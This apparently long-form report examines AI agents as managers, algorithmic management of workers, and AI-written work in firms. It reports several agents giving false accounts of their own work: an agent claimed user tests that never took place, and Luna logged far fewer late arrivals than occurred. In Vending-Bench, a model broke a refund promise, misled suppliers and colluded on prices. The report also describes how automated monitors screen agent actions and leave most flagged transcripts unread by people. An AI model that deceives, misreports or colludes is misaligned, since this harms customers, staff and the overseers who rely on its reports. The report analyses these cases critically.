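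The agents were unreliable when they reported their work to Ratliff. In an article for WIRED, he describes a call in which the agent Ash said that user testing had finished, though none had taken place, and that the app was running 40% faster on phones. Each agent kept a written memory of what it had done, so an invented achievement went into the file and the agent later treated it as fact. Better memory would have made this worse, because an agent that reliably remembers a false report will repeat it with more confidence.

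The agents also did nothing unless something prompted them, and then had trouble stopping. Ratliff joked that a chat about hiking sounded like plans for a company retreat. The agents exchanged more than 150 messages about the retreat and used up the $30 of credit he had bought to run them. His attempts to stop them set off more replies.

The AI systems later supervised a human intern. One intern at a company built for a podcast can't show how people in general respond to AI supervisors, but the risk to the intern is clear. The AI systems regularly made up what the company had done and what it needed next, and a junior employee relies on her boss to know both.

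### What simulations add

A simulated business can run hundreds of times without costing anyone a job, so it allows comparisons that a single shop can't.

In 2024 researchers connected with the University of Cambridge had 344 people, some of them students and some bank executives, run a simulated car company. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir and colleagues, 2024) compares their results with those of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. GPT-4o did better on most measures, including profit, but the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner than the best students. It had tuned the company closely to normal conditions and was poorly prepared when demand in the game collapsed as it did in the COVID-19 pandemic. The result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is old and the game had no staff, customers or suppliers who could object to decisions.

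Andon Labs' own simulation, Vending-Bench, is closer to its live trials. An agent starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. In the first version, from February 2025, the best model ended, on average, with more than twice as much as the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs. In one, an agent wrongly concluded that its business had closed and reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

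The second version simulates a full year. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro finished with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. These scores show progress at keeping a business going over a long period, which is where the 2025 models failed worst.

Andon Labs also looked at how Opus 4.6 made its money. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. It gave suppliers false information about its other offers, and in a version with several competing machines it arranged with its rivals to keep prices up. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. This fits what Köbis and colleagues found about dishonesty under vague instructions to make a profit, although here the dishonesty could occur without any person wanting it.

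Luna was too soft on a late employee in a real shop, but models from the same family cheated customers in a simulated one. Their instructions and situations differed. An agent tends to accommodate a worker who has an excuse, but may treat people as obstacles when it has a single number to maximise. Petersson told TIME that developers are increasingly training models to be more ruthless in following goals. Luna's leniency is therefore a poor guide to how future AI managers will treat their staff.

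### Which failures newer models have reduced

Failures of memory are the easiest to fix. Luna lost the handbook and the rota, but a firm could give the agent both at the start of every working day. Claudius did better once it had proper records of customers and stock. Anthropic changed the model and the tools in the same phase, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. However, Anthropic's emphasis on procedures suggests that the tools mattered a good deal.

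There is much less sign of progress on initiative. Claude Fable 5 was newer than the model that recommended the dismissal, but it still let a 91-minute delay pass. Ordinary payroll software could flag the third late arrival in a month and prompt the agent to propose a response. But whoever writes such prompts then controls much of what the agent does. At the garden centres, a regional director who wanted to get rid of a cashier could ask the agent to reconsider her "fit" and then describe the result as the agent's decision.

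The AIs in these trials told two kinds of untruth, and progress on one may not help with the other. Luna's claim about tea and Ash's claim about user testing were inventions that served no purpose. Better models and better records might make these rarer, though Luna made its mistake in 2026. The lie about the unpaid refund in Vending-Bench made money, and the model that told it was more capable than its predecessors.

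The agents' judgement has been mixed. Claudius priced its goods better in the second phase and stopped making regular losses, but Anthropic still found it naive about contracts, security and impersonation. The mistakes with Mona's eggs and the toilet seat covers happened in 2026. They are funny partly because they cost little. An agent that accepts an unsupported claim about a supplier or an employee makes the same kind of mistake, but one that would be harder for staff to notice.

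These failures are also relevant to whether an AI's record should settle a disagreement. If payroll had treated Luna's log as final, it would have counted six late arrivals instead of 17. That error happened to favour the worker, but another might reduce someone's pay.

### How far a few sites can go

Andon Labs benefits from attention, and it got a great deal from the first dismissal by an AI boss. Anthropic supplies the model, and Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the shop as backed by Anthropic. Andon Labs wants to show that an AI can manage people, but it also builds its reputation by finding failures, and it published the leading question and the 11 missing late arrivals when it could have withheld them. The main difficulty is that outsiders see only the logs Andon Labs chooses to release.

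The trials show that an AI agent can open a shop, stock it, hire people and keep it trading for months, which a sceptic in 2024 could reasonably have doubted. They also show that particular failures happen in practice, since one well-documented case is enough to establish that.

The shop's results can't show how often such failures happen, and there was no similar shop under a human manager to compare them with. Luna ran on at least three different models between April and July, so the results can't be attributed to any one model. People at Andon Labs stepped in when they saw fit, which protected the staff but makes it hard to say how the shop would have done without their intervention. Some customers came because an AI ran the shop, which may have raised sales above what an AI-run shop would get without the novelty.

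One employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under "a damn near non-entity" of a boss, and he worried more about Luna's failure to make money than about the dismissal. Carson told TIME that he disliked the arrangement but needed the work. Their position was unusual because a human employer guaranteed their wages and could overrule Luna. A chain of garden centres that appointed an AI manager to save money would have less reason to pay someone to read the AI's messages, and its staff might find the AI harder to ignore.

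## Automated management in use, and what surveys find

Luna manages one shop with a handful of staff. Software without a job title already manages far more people, mostly through a five-step loop. It collects data about workers, assigns the next piece of work, measures their performance, converts the measurements into a rating, and uses the rating to set pay or start disciplinary action. The results then feed into the next assignment. A human supervisor does the same things but sees only part of each day, while the software can record every trip or scan.

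### One trip and one shift

When a ride-hailing driver opens the app, it starts tracking her location. It offers her a trip at a stated fare, which she has a few seconds to accept. After the trip, the passenger rates her from one to five stars. The app updates her average rating, records that she accepted the trip, deducts the company's share of the fare and credits her with the rest. If her average falls too low, or the software flags her for suspected fraud, she may lose access to her account.

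People can intervene at several points. The driver can refuse the trip, although a record of refusals may count against her. Support staff can correct the fare if she complains. A reviewer can stop a suspension if the company gives the reviewer enough knowledge and authority. The Amsterdam court found that Uber had not shown that it did so. The people with the most control are the managers and engineers who decide, before the driver leaves home, how the app sets fares and which rating is too low.

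In a warehouse, the loop can repeat every few seconds. A worker shelving goods scans each item with a handheld device. In a decision published in January 2024, the French regulator CNIL described three measurements that Amazon took from these scanners in its French warehouses. One flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the last, because rushing can cause mistakes. The other two recorded gaps in scanning of one to ten minutes and of more than ten minutes.

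Suppose a conveyor belt jams for twelve minutes. The scanner records a gap in the worker's scans but not the reason. A supervisor who walks over can see the jam and excuse her. If nobody does, the gap lowers her rate for the week, and a low rate can lead to a warning. A personnel manager can still cancel the warning, but only by believing the worker over the record. The record therefore takes precedence by default when the two disagree.

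Software can also start the discipline step without a person. In a letter that The Verge reported on in 2019, Amazon's lawyer described a system that generated warnings and dismissals over productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override it.

Even an accurate record is incomplete. Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) note in *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* that a system can track only activity that somebody has managed to put into code. A worker who stops to help a colleague lift a heavy box loses time on her own recorded work and may get no credit for helping.

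### What happened to drivers' pay

Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford studied 1.5 million trips by 258 Uber drivers in the United Kingdom for *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). They compared the drivers' work before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing there in 2023. Under dynamic pricing, an algorithm varies the fare and the driver's pay from trip to trip, instead of applying fixed rates for time and distance.

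After the change, drivers' average hourly earnings, adjusted for inflation and before costs, fell from about £22 to £19. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%. Drivers also spent longer waiting for work, their pay became harder to predict, and the differences between drivers grew.

Uber's larger share of fares explains only part of the fall in drivers' hourly earnings. If fares had stayed the same, drivers would have kept £71 of every £100 instead of £75, a cut of about 5%. Hourly earnings fell by about 14%, so longer waits or other changes probably mattered more. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the algorithm, for example if more drivers joined the app. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not have been typical. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

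Algorithmic dispatch also benefits drivers, because a firm can more easily let them choose their hours when software finds a replacement for each driver who goes home. In *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), Chen, Chevalier and colleagues estimated that American Uber drivers, who could start and stop whenever they liked, had more than twice the surplus they would have had under less flexible arrangements. Surplus here means earnings above the least they would have accepted for those hours. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, and the data are older than the British pricing change.

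Software can also apply the same pay formula to everyone, which can prevent a manager from favouring men but doesn't guarantee equal pay. Cook, Diamond and colleagues, in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), studied more than a million American Uber drivers whose pay formula took no account of gender. Men still earned about 7% more an hour, which the researchers attributed to differences in experience with the app, where drivers chose to work, and driving speed.

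### Pace, injuries and safety

In 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's health and labour committee reported that Amazon's warehouses had recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023. The report also described an internal Amazon study, Project Soteria, that linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon rejected the report and said a later internal review had found the study's analysis faulty.

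The injury rate doesn't isolate the effect of the software, because human managers set the pace of work and could also set it too high in a warehouse without scanners. But scanners let managers enforce a target on every worker in every hour, which a supervisor with a clipboard could not do.

For *Pain Points* (2023), Gutelius and Pinto surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 American states. Of these, 41% said they had been injured while working there, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion. Workers who had been hurt may have been more likely to respond, so these percentages could be too high for the whole workforce.

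FEPS, a think tank linked to Europe's centre-left parties, reports on a survey of warehouse workers in Sweden, where unions are strong. Workers under more algorithmic control felt they had less autonomy and a heavier workload. They also trusted their employer less and felt less trusted.

Automated records can improve compliance with safety rules without reducing accidents. From December 2017, the United States required most long-distance lorry drivers to log their hours electronically instead of on paper. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring*, found that drivers then broke the limits on working hours less often, but that crashes did not fall. Inspectors caught drivers at small firms speeding more often, perhaps because they were trying to cover the same distance in fewer hours.

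Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues review case studies with better results, in which digital management reduced physical risks or spared workers routine paperwork. These cases show that the harms are avoidable, but not how often employers avoid them.

### What managers say about the tools

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, ran the first representative survey of algorithmic management among employers in several countries and published the full results as *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, the OECD's summary, reports that over 6,000 mid-level managers answered in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The researchers asked about 15 uses of software, from allocating shifts to punishing poor performance, and counted a firm as an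 adopter if it used software for at least one of them.

| Share of firms using software to | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do any of the 15 things | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

Across all six countries, more firms used software to reward good performance (23%) than to sanction poor performance (14%). American firms also used many more of the 15 tools, and over three-quarters of their managers reported ten or more.

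Among managers who use the tools, 60% said their own decisions had improved. They credited better information, greater speed and more freedom to decide. But managers' opinions of their own decisions are weak evidence that the decisions got better. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to report no effect or an increase.

Managers' most common complaint, reported by some 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong. Being unable to follow the software's logic and poor protection of workers' health followed at 27% each. Managers could report more than one problem. Most of this software has no job title, so firms can have trouble deciding who answers for a system even if they never call it an employee.

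Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, so many of the managers who found accountability unclear must work at firms that have them. A firm can, for example, write guidelines on using its scheduling software without naming who has to explain a bad rota.

### Why workers report less of it

Workers report much less algorithmic management than their employers do. The latest figures come from a 2024 survey by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions, and appear in its *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026). Among EU employees, 19% said software tracks their performance, 18% said it assigns their tasks and 10% said it sets their hours. The full survey covered over 36,600 people in 35 countries, according to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026).

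Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre report on a larger survey, AIM-WORK. Interviewers telephoned 70,316 people across the EU in late 2024 and early 2025.

| | OECD | Eurofound | Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Managers | Employees | Workers, including the self-employed |
| What counts | Any of 15 uses of software in the firm | A program that monitors, assigns tasks or sets hours | Automatic systems that do a manager's task with little or no human input |
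| Main result for Europe | 79% of firms in four countries | 19% monitored, 18% assigned tasks, 10% given hours | 24% given hours, 21% assigned tasks |

The 79% is a share of firms, while the other figures are shares of people. Suppose ten firms each employ 100 people, and eight of them each use scheduling software for 25 of their staff. A survey of employers would find the software in 80% of firms, but only 20% of workers would report it.

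The surveys also define algorithmic management differently. The OECD survey counts any firm that records working time electronically as an adopter. In AIM-WORK, 37% of workers have their hours digitally monitored, but the researchers count this separately from algorithmic management. They argue that the broader definition lumps together harmless timekeeping and intrusive control, which makes it harder to study how each affects workers.

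Some workers may also not know what their employer's software does. *Algorithmic management*, by the service workers' union federation UNI Europa, describes a survey of about 1,400 workers under the headline that one in three are "left in the dark". The survey ran online in early 2022 (UNI Europa, 2025), so its results are dated and are little guide to how many workers in general are unaware.

The two large surveys of workers differ on how many have their hours set by software, with 10% in Eurofound's survey and 24% in AIM-WORK. The AIM-WORK interviewers asked whether people's shifts are "automatically allocated to them via a digital device". A shop assistant whose manager writes the rota by hand and sends it through an app might answer yes to that, but tell Eurofound that no program determines her hours. The lower figure is probably closer to the share of people whose hours software decides.

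### Autonomy and strain

Eurofound found that employees under algorithmic management report heavier demands, especially in the amount of work, and more job strain, meaning that the demands exceed the resources they have to meet them. Performance monitoring had the worst results. Among people in already strained jobs, those monitored by software reported more exhaustion, more work-family conflict, and less engagement.

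The results for scheduling were more mixed. Employees with automated schedules were more likely to be in strained jobs, but within those jobs, automated scheduling was associated with slightly less harm to well-being, an effect that was only marginally significant. A predictable rota might make a hard job easier to live with, but the survey didn't test that explanation.

Using the AIM-WORK data, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found that workers under algorithmic management have less autonomy, are less able to take breaks and feel more stress. The links were strongest for software that directs how people do a task and how fast. Workers subject to several practices at once tended to fare worse.

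Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found no significant harm in one combination of monitoring and algorithmic management, common in finance, in which software monitors computer activity and rates performance. It affects about 9% of EU workers. Another 7%, many of them in transport and logistics, have software that tracks their location and directs their tasks. They report more stress and less autonomy, as do the 2% who are subject to every form of monitoring and algorithmic management in the study.

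These findings are all associations. Employers may install monitoring where the work is already fast and stressful, and a single survey can't separate that from stress caused by the monitoring. The differences between countries suggest that the technology isn't the whole cause. *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (Mariscal De Gante Martin, Gonzalez Vazquez and Fernandez Macias, 2026) found the harms almost entirely in central and eastern member states, with generally neutral results in the west. It attributes the difference to labour-market institutions. The Swedish warehouse survey is a reason not to rely on those institutions alone.

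Staff can also help design the system. Milanez, in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, describes a laboratory experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed a simulated system and agreed on designs they thought would improve jobs while keeping the productivity gains. The experiment shows that such agreement is possible, but because the system was simulated, it did not test whether the designs would work on a factory floor.

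### How the authority feels from below

Most of the software in these surveys assigns or rates work and doesn't make strategic decisions, such as which products to sell or whether to close a shop. The European Parliament's research service reports that most current tools assist human managers rather than fully automating their decisions (EPRS, 2025). The surveys therefore provide good evidence about directing staff, which is one part of a senior AI agent's job, but almost none about strategy. They also count conventional software together with AI, so they can't show how people would respond to an agent that can discuss its instructions.

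The interviews by Lee and colleagues come closer to senior work, because two of the five people with an AI in the manager position were a recruiting director and a marketing manager. Their systems only made recommendations, yet the recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." An AI system can therefore gain authority over senior staff even when it has no right to give them orders.

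People in lower-level jobs talked more about patterns than about single decisions. A crew member at a restaurant chain wanted to know why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the bar. He suspected that it favoured faster workers but had no way to check. He needed to see how the system had shared out the good and bad stations over several weeks, which an explanation of one day's assignment wouldn't have shown.

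He also missed talking to managers and other workers, which he used to do more often. Those conversations had been a way to ask for exceptions and learn the job. When someone came to check, the crew followed the system for a while and then went back to working as they liked. A supply chain analyst complained that one person who ignores the system "breaks everything for everyone else."

*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines "manager clones", AI agents trained on a particular manager's messages and past decisions, which might attend meetings or approve requests in her place. The researchers held six workshops with 13 managers and 10 workers, who wrote short stories about such clones and discussed them. The participants were imagining clones rather than describing experience with them, so the study is evidence of what people hope for and fear.

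They thought a clone could usefully approve expenses and leave, answer questions while the manager was travelling, and pass on complaints that workers were afraid to make in person. One manager proposed letting her clone approve a range of decisions alone and refer the rest to her, an arrangement similar to the garden-centre agent's £500 limit.

Managers worried about their authority and their jobs. One asked what purpose his position would serve if his agent could do the work. Another imagined coming back to find he had been blamed for things the clone had said. Workers also feared being blamed for following a clone's advice that turned out to be wrong.

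Workers also worried about recognition and promotion. One explained that to get promoted, she needs to show her boss the value of her work, which she does through weekly updates and casual chats. A clone could take in the same update without the boss ever learning who had done well. Another worker thought he would lose respect for a manager who sent a clone to a one-to-one meeting.

Surveys of autonomy and strain would miss one harm that these fears suggest. An AI manager might give a junior employee good instructions and fair ratings but leave her without a senior person who knows her work and will argue for her promotion.

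The participants disagreed about where a clone would do least harm. A vice president thought it could run induction sessions for new staff, which he called repetitive and a waste of time. A worker with less than two years' experience said induction was when she would most want a real person. Some participants proposed a protected right to ask for a human-only meeting, because junior staff may find it hard to refuse a clone.

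## Workplaces where AI work already goes first

The manager clones in those workshops were imaginary, but several companies already favour AI work in some way. The most explicit rules concern money and jobs. In software teams, AI-written code now takes up much more of reviewers' time, though nobody told reviewers to read it first.

### Hiring only where AI falls short

In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops, published a memo telling staff that teams had to show why they couldn't get the work done with AI before asking for more people or resources. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) quotes Shopify's description of effective AI use as "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. It also reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt AI tools.

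Later that month Luis von Ahn, who runs the language-learning company Duolingo, told staff that the company would be "AI-first". Teams could add staff only if they couldn't automate more of their work, and the company would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. After a public backlash, von Ahn wrote in May that he did not see AI as replacing employees and that Duolingo was hiring as fast as before.

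These rules give AI a claim on resources by shifting the burden of proof. If the garden centre chain adopted one, it would have to show that its AI agent couldn't do the plant buyer's job before hiring a new buyer, but nobody would have to show that the agent could do the job well. That is reasonable where a firm hires out of habit, a trial with AI is cheap, and mistakes come to light quickly. At the garden centres, though, a poor order of shrubs in November might not be noticed until April.

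Total staff numbers are a poor measure of such a rule's effect. Duolingo's steady hiring could mean that the rule prevented few hires, or that the company was growing fast enough to need people anyway. A firm could settle this by publishing how many staff requests it refused because of AI, and how well AI then did the work.

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when replacing human agents with AI, and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

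Klarna added people for the customers its AI assistant served badly and left the rest to the assistant. The assistant's work kept growing despite this change, which news stories often present as a retreat from AI. In November 2025 Klarna put that work at the equivalent of 853 human agents.

### What happened to reviewers when output doubled

A study by He and colleagues uses the records of an unnamed mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally checks before it is merged into the shared code. The data cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

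The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with how output changed among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither of them statistically significant, although the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice. Developers don't seem to have raised their numbers by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

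The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools. Monthly spending per developer on the main one, Claude Code, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Output per developer grew to about 1.7 times its earlier level over those months, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the kind of review changed.

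| Share of pull requests with | Before the surge | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose ninefold, from about 11 to 99, and the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65. People did more careful reviewing in total, but far more code went in without anyone looking at it.

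The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers who left no comment may have read the code and found nothing wrong, but the pattern is what Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts when a queue grows and checking everything becomes impractical.

The company's code did not get obviously worse. Developers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and those who submitted AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. These measures would miss security holes that nobody has found yet, and code that works now but will be hard to change in two years.

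#### Did the AI's code go first?

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written waited about 15% longer for their first human review than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They then took about 20% longer to get from that review to a final decision. The label may have gone to harder changes, so AI authorship may not have caused the delay, but reviewers clearly weren't putting individual AI-written pull requests ahead of others. AI work took up their time because there was so much of it, with about 90% of pull requests carrying the label by the end of the study.

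Late in the period, the company also began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. These skipped the queue for human review, which is a stronger form of priority than going to the front of it.

That change made the company look faster than its reviewers were. Among all merged pull requests, the slowest tenth took at least 66 hours from first edit to merging at the 2025 peak, and that figure then fell. Among those with comments written by a person, the same figure rose from about 63 hours before the surge to 114 at its peak, and was still about 73 in 2026. These times include writing the code as well as waiting. A developer who wanted a colleague to read her work properly was probably still waiting longer than before the surge, whether or not she had used AI to write it.

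The company was keen on AI and had many new projects, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

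The rate was lowest for "fleet operators", who run many agents at once, and dropped below 30% for their pull requests. But the same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference. Some of them may have worked with little review because they were experienced or in charge of the project.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's written instructions to agents, which state that code "must not be reviewed by humans". A firm could defend this rule if automated tests catch mistakes better than tired reviewers do. In a survey in the same paper, developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume. The most overloaded teams may have been the quickest to adopt AI review, so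 the survey can't show that AI review failed to help them.

### More code than finished software

Speeding up the first stage of a job helps little if work piles up at later stages. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with data on their use of AI tools. They compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who hadn't. Autocomplete raised the number of saved code changes by 40%. Adding agents that work in conversation with the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

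The paper came out in May 2026, and MIT Sloan summarised it in September. The same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (versions for people to use). In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps but no rise in total use.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by arguing that people still have to do some of the steps, and that AI is a poor substitute for their effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero means that two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while a high one means that more of either can make up for less of the other.

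A textbook formula gives a feel for how low that is. Let A be the amount of AI work and H the amount of human effort, both starting at 1, and suppose that the two matter equally at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by 24%, or by 36% if human effort also rises by a tenth. With human effort unchanged, even unlimited AI work would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are a simplifying assumption, and Demirer and colleagues' own model may be more complicated, but the 24% is close to the 30% they observed for releases.

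On these figures, a firm that has already automated most of its writing would gain more from another reviewer than from more AI. An "AI-first" hiring rule makes that reviewer harder to get, because the team would have to argue that AI couldn't do the reviewing, even though AI review may well be available and look adequate. A better rule would direct money to wherever work is piling up.

Human code review has also become the constraint at the AI developer Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company compares this to Amdahl's law in computer design, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up most of the time.

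### What it means for Claude to "lead" research

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Here "leads" means something more modest than being head of research for a quarter of the company.

Anthropic measured AI involvement in work on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Raj gives the definitions in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

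Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a training run has slowed down. Claude searches the logs, tests several explanations and writes a fix, while the researcher checks in occasionally and decides whether to use it. Claude would "lead" this task in the same sense that many junior employees lead work, although the researcher chose the problem and Claude directed nobody.

The rise since February may also exaggerate the change in how people work. A task moves from "collaborates" to "leads" when the human's direction becomes loose enough, so a small gain in the AI's independence could reclassify many tasks at once.

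Anthropic also rated its own work to produce the figure. Rating how closely a person directed a task takes some judgement, and a rating could easily understate a researcher's part if she talked a problem through over lunch and left no record of it. Asking outsiders to rate a sample of the same tasks, without seeing Anthropic's ratings, would help show how large this error is.

Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, extensive access for an outside check, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

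#### How much people still supervise

Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any time in August. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000. The monitoring system also flags some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The researchers who set the tasks also supervise them, so these reviews aren't the only human oversight. But software selects which transcripts the reviewers see, and a serious problem that it ranks low may never reach them.

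OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out cases where the result was uncertain.

The figure covers only successes, so agents finished an even smaller share of all such tasks alone. If 70 of 100 attempts had succeeded, for example, fewer than 35 would have succeeded without help. The page doesn't distinguish between minor help from a researcher, such as correcting a file name, and rescuing the whole experiment.

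OpenAI's figure doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a person can intervene in a task that Claude "leads". Both companies describe agents that do long stretches of work on problems people have chosen. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what its agents write. Neither company reports how often a researcher and an agent disagreed, or whose view prevailed. The figures are therefore no evidence that either company puts an agent's view first when it disagrees with a researcher.

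AI agents already use a lot of computing at OpenAI. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This spending supports the people who direct the agents, so the agents aren't competing with them for it. However, several teams that held office hours for colleagues with technical problems saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Agents may well give quicker answers, but new researchers lose an easy way to learn from senior staff.

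### How long human work waits

None of these studies measured how long human work waits under a rule that puts AI work first. The study by He and colleagues came closest, but the company in that study had no such rule for its reviewers. The researchers also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others from the same month, which can't show how quickly the others would have moved without the large volume of AI work.

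A firm that adopted an AI-first rule could find out from records that many helpdesk and approval systems already keep. For each request, it would need:

- who made it, including whether a person had asked an agent to submit it for her
- when it arrived, when someone started on it and when they finished
- how urgent it was, and what the delay held up
- whether the person gave up before getting an answer.

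It would also need a comparison, so the garden centres could put the agent's requests first in some weeks, chosen at random, and handle all requests in order of arrival in the others. The chain should look at the longest waits as well as the average, since a shop manager who usually waits ten minutes may still spend a whole Saturday waiting once a month.

The queueing model predicts that staff will wait much longer when the director is busy. A small increase might be good news, or it might mean the director had started approving the agent's requests without reading them. To find out which, the chain could add a few faulty requests to the queue, with a way to cancel them before any money moved, and count how many she caught.

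## Cases of delegated authority and who answered for them

Few organisations test how well their managers check requests by planting faulty ones. When people trust a system too much, outsiders usually learn about it years later, from a court or a public inquiry. Court and inquiry records document what happened to people who told their employer or government that the computer was wrong, which surveys and short trials can't do.

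The cases are easier to compare on four points: what the organisation delegated, who could overrule the system, whose decision stood when a person disagreed with it, and who answered for the result. For the AI systems with the grandest titles, most of this information is missing because the organisations published little beyond an announcement.

### Two board members and a chief executive

In May 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board, with a vote on which companies to back. VITAL analysed data on life-science companies, such as their clinical trials, patents and earlier funding. It could not legally be a director, so it was at most an observer. In a 2017 interview with the Nikkei Asian Review, the firm's managing partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, said the board had agreed not to invest in any company without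 VITAL's support.

If the firm kept to that agreement, VITAL had real but narrow authority, since it could block an investment but couldn't make one. The partners could also drop the agreement at any time. Kaminskiy credited VITAL with keeping the firm out of overhyped companies that might have ruined it. That is possible, but nobody can tell whether its vetoes were good, because there is no independent record of VITAL's votes, of any disagreement with the partners, or of how the companies it rejected later performed.

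NetDragon, a Chinese online games company, announced in August 2022 that an AI system called Tang Yu would be the rotating chief executive of its main subsidiary. The company said Tang Yu would speed up routine work and be a data hub and analytical tool for daily decisions, which sounds more like an assistant's job. The parent company kept a human chief executive. Some press stories later credited Tang Yu with a rise in NetDragon's share price, but a share price is not evidence of who made a decision. No independent record shows what Tang Yu could decide alone or who could reverse it.

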